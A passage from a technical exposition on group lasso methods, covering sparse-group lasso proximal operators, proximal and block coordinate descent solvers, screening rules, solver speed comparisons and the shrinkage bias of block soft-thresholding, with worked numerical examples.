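The value 2/3 comes from the subgradients. Under the lasso, an irrelevant predictor stays out of a regression if its absolute correlation with that regression's residual is below λ. Under ℓ1/ℓ∞, its absolute correlations in the two regressions must sum to less than λ, which is harder to satisfy. The penalty shrinks the relevant coefficients, which changes these correlations, and Negahban and Wainwright show that the sum of the squared subgradients over the relevant predictors controls how many observations the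 method needs. In a single lasso, each relevant coefficient contributes 1, for a total of s. Under ℓ1/ℓ∞, the 2(1 − α)s predictors that are relevant to one regression also contribute 1 each. The αs shared predictors, if their coefficients are equal, have the subgradient (½, ½) and contribute ¼ + ¼ = ½ each. The total is therefore (2 − 1.5α)s, which equals s at α = 2/3.

This calculation assumes that each shared predictor has coefficients of almost the same absolute value in both regressions. If the absolute values differ by more than λ, the subgradient is (1, 0), each shared predictor contributes 1, and the total rises to (2 − α)s. The penalty then never beats the lasso, and matches it only when the overlap is complete. A point on a circle has coordinates of equal absolute value only on the diagonals, so a circular feature violates the assumption almost everywhere.

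### Two norms with the same symbol

Readers looking for code or formulas need to check which norm an author means, because the order of the subscripts varies. *The fastest ℓ1,∞ prox in the west* (Béjar, Dokmanić and Vidal, 2019) puts the inner norm first, so its ℓ1,∞ norm is the largest ℓ1 norm of any block, and the penalty described above is written ℓ∞,1. The two norms are duals of each other, and their proximal operators behave very differently.

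For the blocks (3, 4) and (0.6, 0.8), the norm that Béjar and colleagues call ℓ1,∞ equals max(7, 1.4) = 7. They show that its proximal operator soft-thresholds the entries of each block, using a separate threshold for each block. With λ = 2, it shrinks the first block to (1, 2) and leaves the second at (0.6, 0.8). With the same λ, the proximal operator for the sum of each block's largest absolute coefficient gives (2.5, 2.5) and (0, 0). Using the first operator when the second is intended would therefore keep the small block at full size and could introduce zeros inside the large one.

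### The sparse-group lasso

Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani (2010), in *A note on the group lasso and a sparse group lasso*, added an ℓ1 term to the group lasso so that it could also select coefficients within the groups it keeps. They weighted the two terms separately and mention a similar penalty in work by Peng and colleagues on the genomics of breast cancer. Simon and colleagues developed the method in *A Sparse-Group Lasso* (2013) for problems in which only a few groups matter, and only a few coefficients within each of those groups.

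The usual form has one overall weight λ and a mixing parameter γ between 0 and 1:

λ(1 − γ)(w₁‖z₁‖ + … + w_G‖z_G‖) + λγ‖z‖₁.

Chen, Bu and Xu (2021), in *Asymptotic Statistical Analysis of Sparse Group LASSO via Approximate Message Passing Algorithm*, use this form with w_g = √p_g. At γ = 0 it is the group lasso and at γ = 1 it is the lasso. The R package *sparsegl* (2022) calls its mixing parameter α. For one block, write τ = λγ for the scalar threshold and θ = λ(1 − γ)w_g for the block threshold. The problem is then

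minimize ½‖z − u‖² + θ‖z‖ + τ‖z‖₁.

### Scalar thresholding first, then block thresholding

The subgradient test gives the zero condition. The solution is z = 0 exactly when u = θs + τt for some vector s of length at most 1 and some vector t with entries between −1 and 1. Friedman and colleagues check this by choosing t to make u − τt as short as possible. Where |u_j| ≤ τ, the entry t_j can cancel the coefficient completely. Where |u_j| is larger, the best choice is the sign of u_j, which leaves |u_j| − τ in absolute value. What remains is therefore v, the scalar soft-threshold of u at τ, and the block is zero when

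‖v‖ ≤ θ.

Coefficients smaller than τ do not help keep a block nonzero, however many there are. A block of sixteen coefficients of 0.9 has length 3.6, but with τ = 1 the whole block is set to zero for any θ.

If ‖v‖ is greater than θ, the solution is the block soft-threshold of v,

z = (1 − θ/‖v‖) · v.

To verify this, we write v = z + θz/‖z‖, which holds because z has the same direction as v and is shorter by θ. The scalar step gives u = v + τt, where t is a subgradient of the ℓ1 norm at v. The block step multiplies v by a positive number, which keeps every sign and every zero, so t is also a subgradient at z. Substituting for v gives u = z + θz/‖z‖ + τt, which is the condition for a minimum at z.

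For u = (0.5, 3, 4) with both thresholds at 1, the scalar step gives (0, 2, 3), which has length 3.61. The block step multiplies this by 1 − 1/3.61 = 0.72 and gives about (0, 1.45, 2.17).

The proof fails if we reverse the steps, because a scalar step at the end changes the block's direction, so the subgradient from the block step is no longer valid. For (0.5, 3, 4), the reversed order gives (0, 1.40, 2.20), where the objective is 9.233 instead of 9.231. The order can also determine whether the whole block is set to zero. With both thresholds at 1, the scalar step turns (2, 1, 1) into (1, 0, 0), which has length 1, so the block step correctly sets it to zero. In the reversed order, the two small coefficients still count toward the block's length during the block step, so the block stays nonzero. The scalar step then removes them and leaves (0.18, 0, 0).

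Jenatton and colleagues prove more generally that if any two groups of coefficients are either disjoint or nested, the proximal operator of the whole penalty can be computed by applying the single-group operators in sequence, with smaller groups before the larger groups that contain them. The sparse-group lasso is the case where the smaller groups are single coefficients. The result holds for Euclidean and ℓ∞ norms but fails for most other ℓq norms.

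### Double shrinkage

Two operations shrink each surviving coefficient. In the example, the scalar step lowers the 4 to 3, and the block step lowers it to 2.17. The length of the pair (3, 4) falls from 5 to 3.61 after the scalar step and to 2.61 after the block step. The length lost in the scalar step depends on how the block spreads over the axes. If k surviving coefficients have equal size, the scalar step removes τ√k from their length, while the block step always removes θ.

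At a fixed λ, the mixture does not always shrink a block more than both the pure group lasso and the pure lasso do. With λ = 2 and w = 1, the thresholds of 1 correspond to γ = ½. The pure group lasso gives (0.30, 1.81, 2.41), with length 3.02, and the pure lasso gives (0, 1, 2), with length 2.24. The mixture gives a block whose length is between these two.

Combining the penalties can also retain a coefficient that the group lasso sets to zero, such as the coefficient of 10 among fifteen zeros at λ = 3. With γ = ½, the scalar threshold is 1.5 and the block threshold is 6, so the coefficient shrinks first to 8.5 and then to 2.5. The block stays in the model, but the estimate is a quarter of the least-squares value, whereas the lasso with the same λ would give 7.

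### When zeros inside a block help

Zeros inside a block are useful when its coordinates have separate meanings and only some of them matter, as with the genes in a biological pathway. Friedman and colleagues illustrated this with one simulated data set of 200 observations and 100 predictors in ten blocks of ten. Each relevant block had between a few and ten nonzero coefficients, all equal to 1 or −1. They judged the sparse-group lasso an effective compromise between the lasso and the group lasso in recovering both the blocks and the individual coefficients. However, a single data set with well-chosen tuning parameters cannot show how often the compromise is the better choice.

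In a broader analysis, Chen and colleagues derived formulas for the method's error in large problems with random Gaussian designs and examined the effect of γ. When the groups closely matched the true pattern of nonzero coefficients, a small γ, which puts most of the weight on the group term, could give a lower mean squared error and false discovery rate than the lasso. Poorly chosen groups made the results worse. The ℓ1 term is therefore most useful when the analyst expects the groups to be only partly right.

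In a plane with arbitrary axes, the same zeros are harmful because the sparse-group penalty is not rotation invariant. With both thresholds at 1, the block (3, 4) becomes (1.45, 2.17), with length 2.61. In the basis whose first axis runs along u, the block is (5, 0) and becomes (3, 0), with length 3. On a circle of radius 5, every point within about 11.5 degrees of an axis loses its smaller coordinate, which affects 26% of the circle. The radius after thresholding varies from 3 on the axes to 2.59 on the diagonals, and this 14% difference comes only from the choice of basis. This distortion could hide part of a real signal, such as the shorter radius that Gupta and colleagues measured for undecided weekdays.

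An ℓ1 term could help a subspace latent in one way, by showing when its block has more coordinates than its feature needs. Suppose the latent has four coordinates but its feature is a circle, which needs only two. For a circle of radius 5, the average ℓ1 norm is about 6.4 if the circle lies in the plane of two axes and 9.0 if it spreads evenly over all four. Training with an ℓ1 term would therefore favour a basis in which two coordinates stay at zero, though the term would still distort the circle within its plane.

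The following table compares the three penalties for a single block with orthonormal rows. As above, v is the scalar soft-threshold of u at τ.

| Penalty | The block is zero when | Effect on the direction of a surviving block | Rotation invariant inside the block |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1/ℓ2 (group lasso) | ‖u‖ ≤ θ | None | Yes |
| ℓ1/ℓ∞ | ‖u‖₁ ≤ λ | Usually turns it towards coefficients of equal size | No |
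| Sparse-group, with τ > 0 | ‖v‖ ≤ θ | Usually turns it towards the axes of the largest coefficients | No |

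## Proximal and block-coordinate algorithms

When rows from different blocks overlap, one application of the block soft-threshold no longer solves the group lasso. Solvers apply it repeatedly, either to all blocks at once (proximal gradient descent) or to one block at a time (block coordinate descent).

### Two overlapping blocks

Let e₁, e₂, e₃ and e₄ be the standard basis vectors of ℝ⁴. Block 1 has the rows e₁ and e₂, and block 2 has the rows 0.6e₁ + 0.8e₃ and e₄. The rows within each block are orthonormal, but the first row of block 2 has an inner product of 0.6 with e₁. The data point x = (3, 4, 0, 0) lies in the plane spanned by block 1, and θ = 1 for both blocks.

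Suppose we compute each block's correlations with x, the inner products xD_gᵀ, and apply the block soft-threshold once. Block 1 has correlations (3, 4), with length 5, and becomes (2.4, 3.2). Block 2 has correlations (1.8, 0), because 0.6 × 3 = 1.8, and becomes (0.8, 0). Both blocks are active, although block 1 alone could reproduce x exactly. The objective is 5.33, and setting block 2 to zero without changing block 1 lowers it to 4.5, so a single pass doesn't solve the problem. Block 2 passes the threshold only because its correlation includes a part of x that block 1 already accounts for.

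### Proximal gradient descent

The misfit ½‖x − zD‖² is smooth, and its gradient is −(x − zD)Dᵀ. The penalty has kinks, but its proximal operator is simple. Proximal gradient descent therefore takes a gradient step on the misfit and then applies the proximal operator of the penalty:

v = z + η(x − zD)Dᵀ,

z_g ← max(1 − ηλw_g/‖v_g‖, 0) · v_g for every block g.

The step size η multiplies the threshold as well as the gradient. To see why, we can write the misfit at a nearby point z + δ as the misfit at z, minus the inner product of (x − zD)Dᵀ with δ, plus ½‖δD‖². Only the last term couples the blocks. If we replace it with ‖δ‖²/(2η), the problem separates into one problem per block. Completing the square turns each of these into the proximal problem for v_g with threshold ηλw_g.

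No step can increase the objective if the replacement never falls below the true misfit. Let L be the largest eigenvalue of DDᵀ. Then ‖δD‖² is at most L‖δ‖², so any step size η up to 1/L meets this condition. *Generalized Forward-Backward Splitting* (Raguet, Fadili and Peyré, 2012) extends the method to several non-smooth penalties and proves convergence for any constant step size below 2/L.

Computing L can be slow, and a step size of 1/L is often smaller than necessary at the current point. Pedregosa and Gidel (2018), in *Adaptive Three Operator Splitting*, instead try a larger step and test the bound at the new point. For least squares the test is ‖δD‖² ≤ ‖δ‖²/η. If it fails, they multiply the step size η by 0.7 and try again. Their algorithm allows two non-smooth terms, and with only one it reduces to proximal gradient descent with this step-size search.

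In the two-block example L = 1.6, so η = 0.625. Starting from zero, the method gives these values:

| Step | Length of block 1 | Length of block 2 | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 12.50 |
| 1 | 2.50 | 0.50 | 5.80 |
| 2 | 3.33 | 0.13 | 4.79 |
| 3 | 3.72 | 0 | 4.54 |
| 4 | 3.89 | 0 | 4.51 |
| Solution | 4.00 | 0 | 4.50 |

Block 2 is active for two steps and then becomes zero. As block 1 grows, the residual x − zD shrinks, and keeping block 2 active no longer reduces the error enough to offset its penalty.

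With η = 1, the first step from zero is the single pass of thresholded correlations. In this example a step of 1 is below 2/L = 1.25, and repeating it reaches the solution on the third step. Sparse autoencoders usually have far more rows than dimensions, so they need smaller steps. When the c rows of D have unit length, the eigenvalues of DDᵀ sum to c. At most d of them are nonzero, so the largest, L, is at least c/d. A dictionary with 16 times as many rows as dimensions therefore has L ≥ 16, and the safe step 1/L is at most 1/16.

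### Acceleration

Beck and Teboulle's fast iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm (FISTA), from 2009, adds momentum. It takes each proximal gradient step from a point y that lies a little beyond the latest iterate, in the direction of the last move:

```
choose η ≤ 1/L;  z ← 0;  y ← 0;  s ← 1
repeat
    v ← y + η (x − yD) Dᵀ
    for each block g:
        z_new,g ← max(1 − ηλw_g / ‖v_g‖, 0) · v_g     (0 if v_g = 0)
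    s_new ← (1 + √(1 + 4s²)) / 2
    y ← z_new + ((s − 1) / s_new) · (z_new − z)
    z ← z_new;  s ← s_new
until z changes very little
```

Replacing the line for y with y ← z_new gives the plain method, without momentum. Momentum adds almost no computation, because the two multiplications by D take up most of the computing time in both versions.

With η = 1/L, the plain method's objective exceeds the minimum by at most L‖z⁰ − z*‖²/(2t) after t steps, where z⁰ is the starting point and z* a solution. The bound for FISTA is 2L‖z⁰ − z*‖²/(t + 1)². Pedregosa and Gidel prove a 1/t rate for the average of their iterates, and Raguet and colleagues cite the 1/t² rate for accelerated methods.

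In the example, the bounds are 12.8/t for the plain method and 51.2/(t + 1)² for the accelerated one. They guarantee an objective within 0.01 of the minimum after 1,280 plain steps or 71 accelerated ones, but the plain method needs only four. The bounds hold for even the worst problem with the same L and starting distance, and this problem becomes much easier once block 2 is zero. Each plain step then multiplies the error in block 1's length by about 0.375. Momentum helps most when the rows overlap heavily and λ is small, because the plain method is then slow.

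### Block coordinate descent

Block coordinate descent solves for one block exactly, or nearly so, while it holds the others fixed. It keeps a running residual r = x − zD:

```
z ← 0;  r ← x
repeat
    for each block g:
        r ← r + z_g D_g          (the residual without block g)
        v ← r D_gᵀ
        if ‖v‖ ≤ λw_g:  z_g ← 0
        else:           z_g ← the best value of block g for this r
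        r ← r − z_g D_g
until a full pass changes z very little
```

If the rows within the block are orthonormal, the block's best value is the block soft-threshold of v. A full pass takes about as much computation as one proximal gradient step, but each block update uses a residual that already includes the latest changes to the other blocks.

In the two-block example, both update orders reach the same solution by different steps. Updating block 1 first sets it to (2.4, 3.2) and leaves the residual (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0). The correlation of this residual with the first row of block 2 is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, and with the second row it is 0. Since 0.36 is less than 1, block 2 stays at zero, and a second pass changes nothing. Updating block 2 first sets it to (0.8, 0), and block 1 then gets a length of 3.73. On the next pass, block 2 has a correlation of 0.61, so it returns to zero and block 1 moves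 to (2.4, 3.2).

A single encoder pass therefore does not solve the penalized problem. An encoder that multiplies x by Dᵀ and thresholds each block once leaves both blocks active. Other encoder weights could avoid the mistake here, for example by projecting x onto only e₃ and e₄ for block 2, which gives zero. But that works because the four rows are linearly independent. When there are more rows than dimensions, no fixed linear readout can cancel the overlap between every pair of blocks. Coordinate descent doesn't need such a readout, because it subtracts the contributions of whichever blocks are active for the given x.

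Bach and colleagues describe block coordinate descent as an efficient alternative to proximal methods for separable norms such as ℓ1/ℓ2. Without separability, coordinate descent can get stuck. For example, the single block u = (3, 4) has length 5, so with θ = 4.5 the solution is nonzero, with length 0.5. But if we start from zero, changing one coefficient at a time can't lower the objective, because 3 and 4 are both below 4.5. Both coefficients have to change together.

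Friedman and colleagues proposed a method for blocks without orthonormal rows. It tests whether the whole block should be zero and, if not, updates the coefficients one by one. They justify this by treating the Euclidean norm as differentiable, but it isn't differentiable at zero. The inner loop can therefore get stuck if it starts at zero, even after the test has shown that the block should be nonzero. To avoid this, it needs to start at a point where the objective is lower than at zero.

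### Blocks without orthonormal rows

When the rows in a block have different lengths or overlap with one another, the block soft-threshold of v is no longer the best value. With M = D_gD_gᵀ and θ = λw_g, a nonzero solution satisfies

zM + θz/‖z‖ = v.

Friedman and colleagues point out that this looks like ridge regression with a penalty that depends on the unknown length ‖z‖. If we knew the length h = ‖z‖, the solution would follow from a linear system. To find h, rotate the block's axes so that M becomes diagonal, with eigenvalues σ₁, …, σ_b. The rotation does not change the penalty. Each coefficient is then z_i = v_i/(σ_i + θ/h), and these coefficients must have total length h, which requires

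v₁²/(σ₁h + θ)² + … + v_b²/(σ_b h + θ)² = 1.

This is one equation in one unknown for a block of any size. When every σ_i is 1, its solution is h = ‖v‖ − θ, which is the block soft-threshold again.

For example, if a block has two perpendicular rows of lengths 2 and 1, then σ = (4, 1). With v = (3, 4) and θ = 1, solving the equation gives h = 3.10 and z = (0.69, 3.03), compared with (0.75, 4) for least squares. The penalty shrinks the first coefficient by 7% and the second by 24%, because the data constrain the second one less. The group lasso preserves the direction of a block only if its rows are perpendicular and equally long.

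*Exact block-wise optimization in group lasso and sparse group lasso*, from 2010, updates each block with one such line search. That same year, Friedman and colleagues had advised against solving for the length, warning that the calculation can divide by a number very close to zero and may not converge. Yang and Hastie (2024), in *A Fast and Scalable Pathwise-Solver for Group Lasso and Elastic Net*, remove both difficulties. As written above, the equation multiplies by h instead of dividing by it, and every denominator is at least θ². The left side also falls steadily along a convex curve as h grows. Newton's method follows the curve's tangent to the target level, so it approaches the root from the left without overshooting.

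Newton's method can be slow at first. In the example, starting from zero, it goes through 0.23, 0.67, 1.32 and 2.09 and takes seven steps to get within 0.01 of the root. Yang and Hastie shorten the search by first using bisection to look for a better starting point between a lower bound and the length of the least-squares solution. In a difficult case they plot, this reduced 34 Newton steps to two bisections and five Newton steps.

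The older alternative is a majorizing step, which replaces M with a multiple t of the identity, where t is at least the largest eigenvalue of M. This is a proximal gradient step on a single block with step size 1/t:

z_g ← the block soft-threshold of z_g + (1/t)(x − zD)D_gᵀ, with threshold θ/t.

The block's largest eigenvalue is at most L, so these steps are at least as long as those that update all the blocks together. Meier, van de Geer and Bühlmann, who extended the group lasso to logistic regression in 2008, had particular reason to use such steps, because with a binary response the curvature of the misfit changes with the coefficients and there is no fixed M to diagonalize. Tseng and Yun's more general framework, block coordinate gradient descent, minimizes a quadratic approximation for one block and then searches along the resulting direction until the objective has fallen far enough.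 *Efficient Block-coordinate Descent Algorithms for the Group Lasso*, also from 2010, fits its updates into this framework but computes the step differently, which made its algorithm faster in practice than Tseng and Yun's implementation.

Each majorizing step takes little computation, but progress is slow when the eigenvalues differ widely. In the example, t must be at least 4, which suits the first coefficient but is four times as large as the second needs. Starting from zero, the block needs about twenty steps to get within 0.01 of the right length. A solver can take just one step per visit before moving to the next block, so comparing these twenty steps with Newton's seven overstates the extra computation. On random blocks, Yang and Hastie found Newton's method 10 to 1,000 times faster than proximal gradient methods for a single block update. For large blocks, the proximal methods had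 not converged after 10,000 iterations.

### Orthonormalizing a block changes the penalty

An obvious shortcut is to replace the rows of each block with orthonormal ones, use the closed form and convert the coefficients back. Simon and Tibshirani (2012), in *Standardization and the Group Lasso Penalty*, examine what this does. Any block with linearly independent rows can be written as D_g = AU_g, where U_g has orthonormal rows and A is an invertible b × b matrix. The block contributes z_gD_g = (z_gA)U_g, so its new coefficients are z_gA. Their length is

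‖z_gA‖ = ‖z_gD_g‖.

The shortcut therefore penalizes the length of the block's contribution to the fit rather than the length of its coefficient vector. Converting the coefficients back to the old basis still gives the solution to this different problem, not the original one.

The two penalties can keep different blocks. For example, if the rows again have lengths 2 and 1, and the residual has components 0.8 and 0.3 along their directions, the vector of correlations with the original rows is (1.6, 0.3). Its length is 1.63, which exceeds θ = 1, so the ordinary group lasso keeps the block. With orthonormal rows, the length is 0.85, which is below θ, so the block is zero.

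Simon and Tibshirani argue for penalizing each group's contribution. In their view, Yuan and Lin designed the original penalty for uncorrelated features, and statisticians then adopted it for correlated ones. They found their standardized group lasso generally more effective on real and simulated data. They also connect it to the best test for including a group among those that don't depend on the group's basis. Yang and Hastie regard the change as a mathematical convenience and prefer to solve the original problem.

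Which penalty is better depends on what the coefficients mean. Friedman and colleagues note that the dummy variables for a set of categories have equal lengths only if the categories are equally common. If one category has 90 observations and another has 10, their squared lengths are 90 and 10. The ordinary penalty shrinks the rare category's coefficient by a larger proportion, which an analyst may want because that estimate is noisier. The individual coefficients of a subspace latent have no such meaning, which favours the standardized penalty or a decoder with orthonormal rows.

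Standardization also fails for very large blocks. If the rows of a block span the whole space, its orthonormal version can reproduce any x. The vector of its correlations with x then has norm ‖x‖, so the penalty can't distinguish two such blocks of the same size. Simon and Tibshirani add a ridge term for cases that need regularization within the group.

### Screening rules and working sets

Most blocks are zero in a sparse solution, so a solver can save a great deal of time by leaving them out. Analysts also usually want solutions for many values of λ. Yang and Hastie typically use 100 values, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from the value at which every block is zero down to between 1% and 0.01% of it. Each solution is the starting point for the next and helps predict which blocks the next one will need.

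Their package, adelie, uses the strong rule. Suppose that z̃ is the solution at λ̃ and the next value is λ < λ̃. The rule discards block g if

‖(x − z̃D)D_gᵀ‖ < w_g(2λ − λ̃).

The rule assumes that a block's correlation with the residual changes no faster than the threshold, which is usually true. If the correlation rises by at most w_g(λ̃ − λ), a block that satisfies the inequality ends up with a correlation below λw_g and is zero. Because the assumption can fail, the solver checks the zero condition for every discarded block afterwards. If any blocks violate it, the solver adds them and solves again.

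In the two-block example, block 2's correlation is 0.36λ̃ at every λ̃ up to 5, so the rule discards the block whenever λ is more than 0.68λ̃. On a path of 100 values down to 1% of the largest, each λ is about 0.955 times the previous one, so the rule discards block 2 at every step and the solver never has to update it. Jumping straight from 5 to 1 would make the right side of the inequality negative, so the rule would discard nothing.

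Safe rules discard only blocks that must be zero at the solution. One kind uses a vector s with ‖sD_gᵀ‖ ≤ λw_g for every block. Any such s gives a lower bound on the objective, ½‖x‖² − ½‖x − s‖². The difference between the current objective and this bound is the duality gap, and the residual at the solution lies within √(2 · gap) of s. The solver can therefore discard a block with orthonormal rows if ‖sD_gᵀ‖ + √(2 · gap) < λw_g.

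We can apply this rule to the proximal gradient steps in the table by setting s to the residual, scaled down until it meets the conditions. After the second step, the left side for block 2 is 1.10, which is too large to show that the block is zero. After the third step, it is 0.39 + 0.32 = 0.71, so block 2 must be zero in the solution. The rule becomes more effective as the solver converges and the gap shrinks.

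*Safe Screening Rules for Group SLOPE* (2025) measures how much safe screening speeds up solvers for group SLOPE, a relative of the group lasso that gives larger weights to blocks with larger norms. Screening made an accelerated proximal gradient solver 3 to 14 times faster on problems with far fewer observations than features, and a stochastic solver 2.5 to 8 times faster on larger problems. Yang and Hastie nevertheless chose the strong rule over safe ones for the group lasso, because it keeps far fewer blocks and rarely discards one wrongly.

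A working-set solver starts with a few promising variables, solves the problem for those alone, and then adds the ones that most violate the optimality conditions. Bertrand, Klopfenstein and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond L1*, use this strategy in the package skglm. At each round, the working set contains at least twice as many variables as are currently nonzero. Within it, skglm runs coordinate descent and periodically applies Anderson acceleration, which extrapolates from the last five iterates. In lasso tests with each component switched on and off, working sets always brought a significant speedup. On two large data sets with small λ, Anderson acceleration helped only in combination with working sets.

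### Speeds of current solvers

Yang and Hastie report that adelie is 3 to 10 times faster than the next fastest group-lasso package. They ran their tests on a laptop with 100 values of λ per problem, mostly using blocks made up of a variable, its square and its cube. On a data set with 7,129 such blocks and 72 patients, adelie took half a second to compute a total of 300 fits for the group lasso, a version with an added ridge term, and pure ridge regression.

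The developers ran these benchmarks themselves, but included a case unfavourable to adelie. In a simulated classification problem with 5,000 blocks and a correlation of 0.95 between variables, adelie was not the fastest, because the strong rule admitted many blocks from the start. With blocks of 100 coefficients, the competing packages had difficulty converging, and Yang and Hastie left out the timings. This is consistent with majorizing steps making slow progress on large blocks. Adelie's advantage may therefore be larger for wide blocks than the headline figure.

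The published timings for skglm are for penalties on single coefficients. On the lasso, skglm was up to about 100 times faster than scikit-learn. It matched or beat the specialized lasso solvers celer and blitz on large data sets and was significantly faster than both on the largest ones. Much of the gain for a single value of λ therefore comes from working sets. Adelie, which computes whole paths, ran at nearly the same speed on the lasso as glmnet, the standard package for lasso paths. The two sets of timings measure different tasks, so they don't show whether adelie or skglm is faster.

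Solvers that find the zeros early also do well in newer comparisons. In lasso tests on eight data sets, *Adaptive Dimension Reduction for Overlapping Group Sparsity* (2026) found celer the fastest overall and attributed this to its ability to identify which coefficients are zero. Celer took 0.03 seconds on one data set with 3,308 observations and 150,358 predictors, but the solution had only one nonzero coefficient, so almost the entire problem could be discarded.

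All these solvers run on ordinary processors (CPUs), where updating blocks one at a time is no handicap. Graphics processors (GPUs) are better suited to methods that update everything at once, because large matrix products keep them busy. Deng and Mazumder (2026), in *ParaDeAl*, take this approach to regression with a fixed limit on the number of nonzero coefficients. Each iteration takes a gradient step, soft-thresholds the coefficients and keeps only the largest. When the selection stops changing, a second stage refits the selected coefficients. On data with more than 100,000 predictors, the method was up to 15 times faster than the best CPU solvers, with almost the same test accuracy.

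Most of this advantage comes from solving many problems together. With about 10,000 observations and 100,000 predictors, one GPU handled 1,000 combinations of settings within an hour, while the best existing algorithms took more than 40 times as long. ParaDeAl selects single coefficients, but the same approach would work for blocks, since the block soft-threshold also treats each block independently. Sparse coding similarly uses one dictionary to solve a separate problem for every data point, so proximal gradient steps for thousands of activations can share matrix products.

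## Shrinkage bias in block soft-thresholding

Even an exact group-lasso solver returns blocks that are too short because the penalty shrinks them. This shrinkage bias has a simple form when the dictionary rows are orthonormal.

### A constant loss of length

The block soft-threshold shortens every surviving block by θ, so a block with least-squares value u loses a fraction θ/‖u‖ of its length. With θ = 2, a block of length 2.5 loses 80%, a block of length 5 loses 40% and a block of length 20 loses 10%. With the weight √p_g, θ = λ√p_g and the relative loss is λ divided by the root-mean-square size of the block's coefficients, so blocks with smaller root-mean-square coefficients lose a larger share, whatever their dimension.

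Block soft-thresholding at 2 shrinks every vector of length 5 in the plane to length 3. With scalar soft-thresholding at 2, the resulting length depends on the vector's angle. It is 3 on an axis, 2.58 at 23.6 degrees from the axis, and 2.17 on a diagonal.

The block rule can remove as much as scalar soft-thresholding. When all b coefficients in a block survive, scalar soft-thresholding at λ removes a vector of length λ√b, which equals the block threshold under the weight √p_g. With λ = 2 and b = 2, the block rule with that weight shrinks a circle of radius 5 to one of radius 2.17, the smallest length the scalar rule returns for points on the original circle. The advantage of the block rule is that it removes the same length in every direction.

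### Rules whose loss fades

Other block rules set the same blocks to zero and preserve direction, but shorten long blocks less. Haltmeier, Li and Munk (2021), in *A Variational View on Statistical Multiscale Estimation*, put several of them into one formula,

z = max(1 − (q/‖u‖)^a, 0) · u,

where q is the cutoff and a is a positive exponent. The choice a = 1 gives the block soft-threshold with θ = q. As a grows without limit, the formula approaches the block hard threshold. The choice a = 2 gives a rule of the James–Stein type, after the statisticians Willard James and Charles Stein. It removes a length of q²/‖u‖, so it acts like a block soft-threshold whose threshold falls as the block grows.

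| Length of u | Soft (a = 1), q = 2 | James–Stein type (a = 2), q = 2 | Hard, q = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 3 | 4.2 | 5 |
| 10 | 8 | 9.6 | 10 |
| 20 | 18 | 19.8 | 20 |

Haltmeier and colleagues compared the scalar versions on a noisy signal of 1,024 points. Soft-thresholding flattened the signal's sharp peaks, hard thresholding added oscillations, and the James–Stein type fell between the two.

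The classical positive-part James–Stein estimator sets the cutoff at q² = b − 2, for noise of variance 1 in each coefficient. This cutoff is too low for selecting blocks. For a plane (b = 2), it is zero, so the estimator changes nothing. For blocks of sixteen coefficients, it is √14 = 3.74, and about 60% of pure-noise blocks survive, although shortened. *Minimax and Adaptive Inference in Nonparametric Function Estimation* (2012) shows that blockwise James–Stein rules can nearly match an oracle that works block by block, provided the threshold is properly chosen.

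### What shrinkage buys

Some shrinkage is justified, because noise makes blocks longer. If the true block is m and each coefficient carries independent noise of variance σ², the expected squared length of u is ‖m‖² + bσ². For σ = 1, *A data-driven block thresholding approach to wavelet estimation* (2009) gives the best factor by which to multiply u when ‖m‖ is known:

‖m‖² / (‖m‖² + b).

For b = 16 and ‖m‖ = 4, the factor is ½, which halves the expected squared error from 16 to 8. For ‖m‖ = 12, the factor is 0.9 and the error is 14.4. The shrinkage that noise justifies therefore decreases as the block's norm grows, as in the James–Stein rule. For a feature of length 5 in a plane with σ = 0.5, the factor is 0.98, which shortens the feature by about 0.1. Block soft-thresholding with θ = 2 shortens it by 2, about twenty times as much.

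The larger threshold lowers the total error only because most blocks are empty. In this plane, the expected squared error without thresholding is 0.5 per block. Block soft-thresholding at 2 reduces the error of an empty block almost to zero but raises that of a block of length 5 to about 4.3, nearly all of it from bias. Thresholding therefore gives a lower total error if fewer than about 12% of the blocks are active.

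A hard threshold at 2 does better still in this example because length 5 is far above the noise, but it does worse when the signal is closer to the noise. A noise block that crosses a hard threshold keeps its full length, while a soft threshold shrinks it close to zero. A hard threshold therefore has to be set higher, which removes more weak features.

*Accurate Prediction of Phase Transitions in Compressed Sensing* (2011) compares the rules by their worst-case mean squared error, with noise of variance 1 and each rule tuned to minimize that error. When 10% of the coefficients are nonzero, the error is 0.450 for hard thresholding, 0.329 for soft thresholding and 0.303 for the best possible rule that treats each coefficient separately. The constant shrinkage in soft thresholding therefore adds little to the worst-case error for single coefficients.

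For large blocks it costs much more. Suppose that a fraction ε of the blocks is active and that b is large, so the length of a noise block is always close to √b. The best threshold in the worst case is then (1 − ε)√b. An empty block keeps a length of ε√b, which is an error of ε² per coefficient. An active block far above the threshold has an error of 1 from noise and (1 − ε)² from the bias. The average is

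(1 − ε)ε² + ε(1 + (1 − ε)²) = 2ε − ε².

The corresponding error for the James–Stein rule is ε, the same as for an oracle that knows which blocks are active. With 10% of blocks active, the error is 0.19 for block soft-thresholding and 0.10 for James–Stein. Bias contributes 0.081 of the 0.19, and noise in the empty blocks contributes only 0.009.

Dey and Donoho (2025), in *Optimal Vector Compressed Sensing Using James Stein Shrinkage*, found the same gap in a problem without noise. They tried to recover N vectors, a fraction ε of them nonzero, from n < N random linear combinations. The standard method minimizes the sum of the vectors' Euclidean norms while fitting the data exactly. It succeeds once n/N exceeds the worst-case error of block soft-thresholding. For high-dimensional vectors and ε = 0.1, it needs about 0.19N combinations, while no method can succeed with fewer than 0.1N. Because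 the fit is exact, a successful recovery has no bias, and shrinkage instead increases the number of combinations needed.

Lengthening the vectors beyond about 20 entries barely helped the standard method. With 50 entries, an iterative algorithm with a James–Stein step needed practically the minimum number of combinations. With only five, it already beat the same algorithm with block soft-thresholding at most sparsity levels. The subspace latents for weekdays or months need only two coordinates, so the advantage for large blocks is weak evidence about them. For small blocks, the main objection to the constant loss is that it distorts the feature.

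### When rescaling can undo the loss

If every active block has the same length, multiplying by a constant fully undoes the shrinkage. For the circle of radius 5, a decoder gain of 5/3 restores the original radius.

The repair fails when lengths vary. Suppose that lengths 3 and 5 are equally frequent and θ = 2. The surviving lengths are 1 and 3. The gain k that minimizes (k − 3)² + (3k − 5)² is

k = (1 · 3 + 3 · 5) / (1² + 3²) = 1.8,

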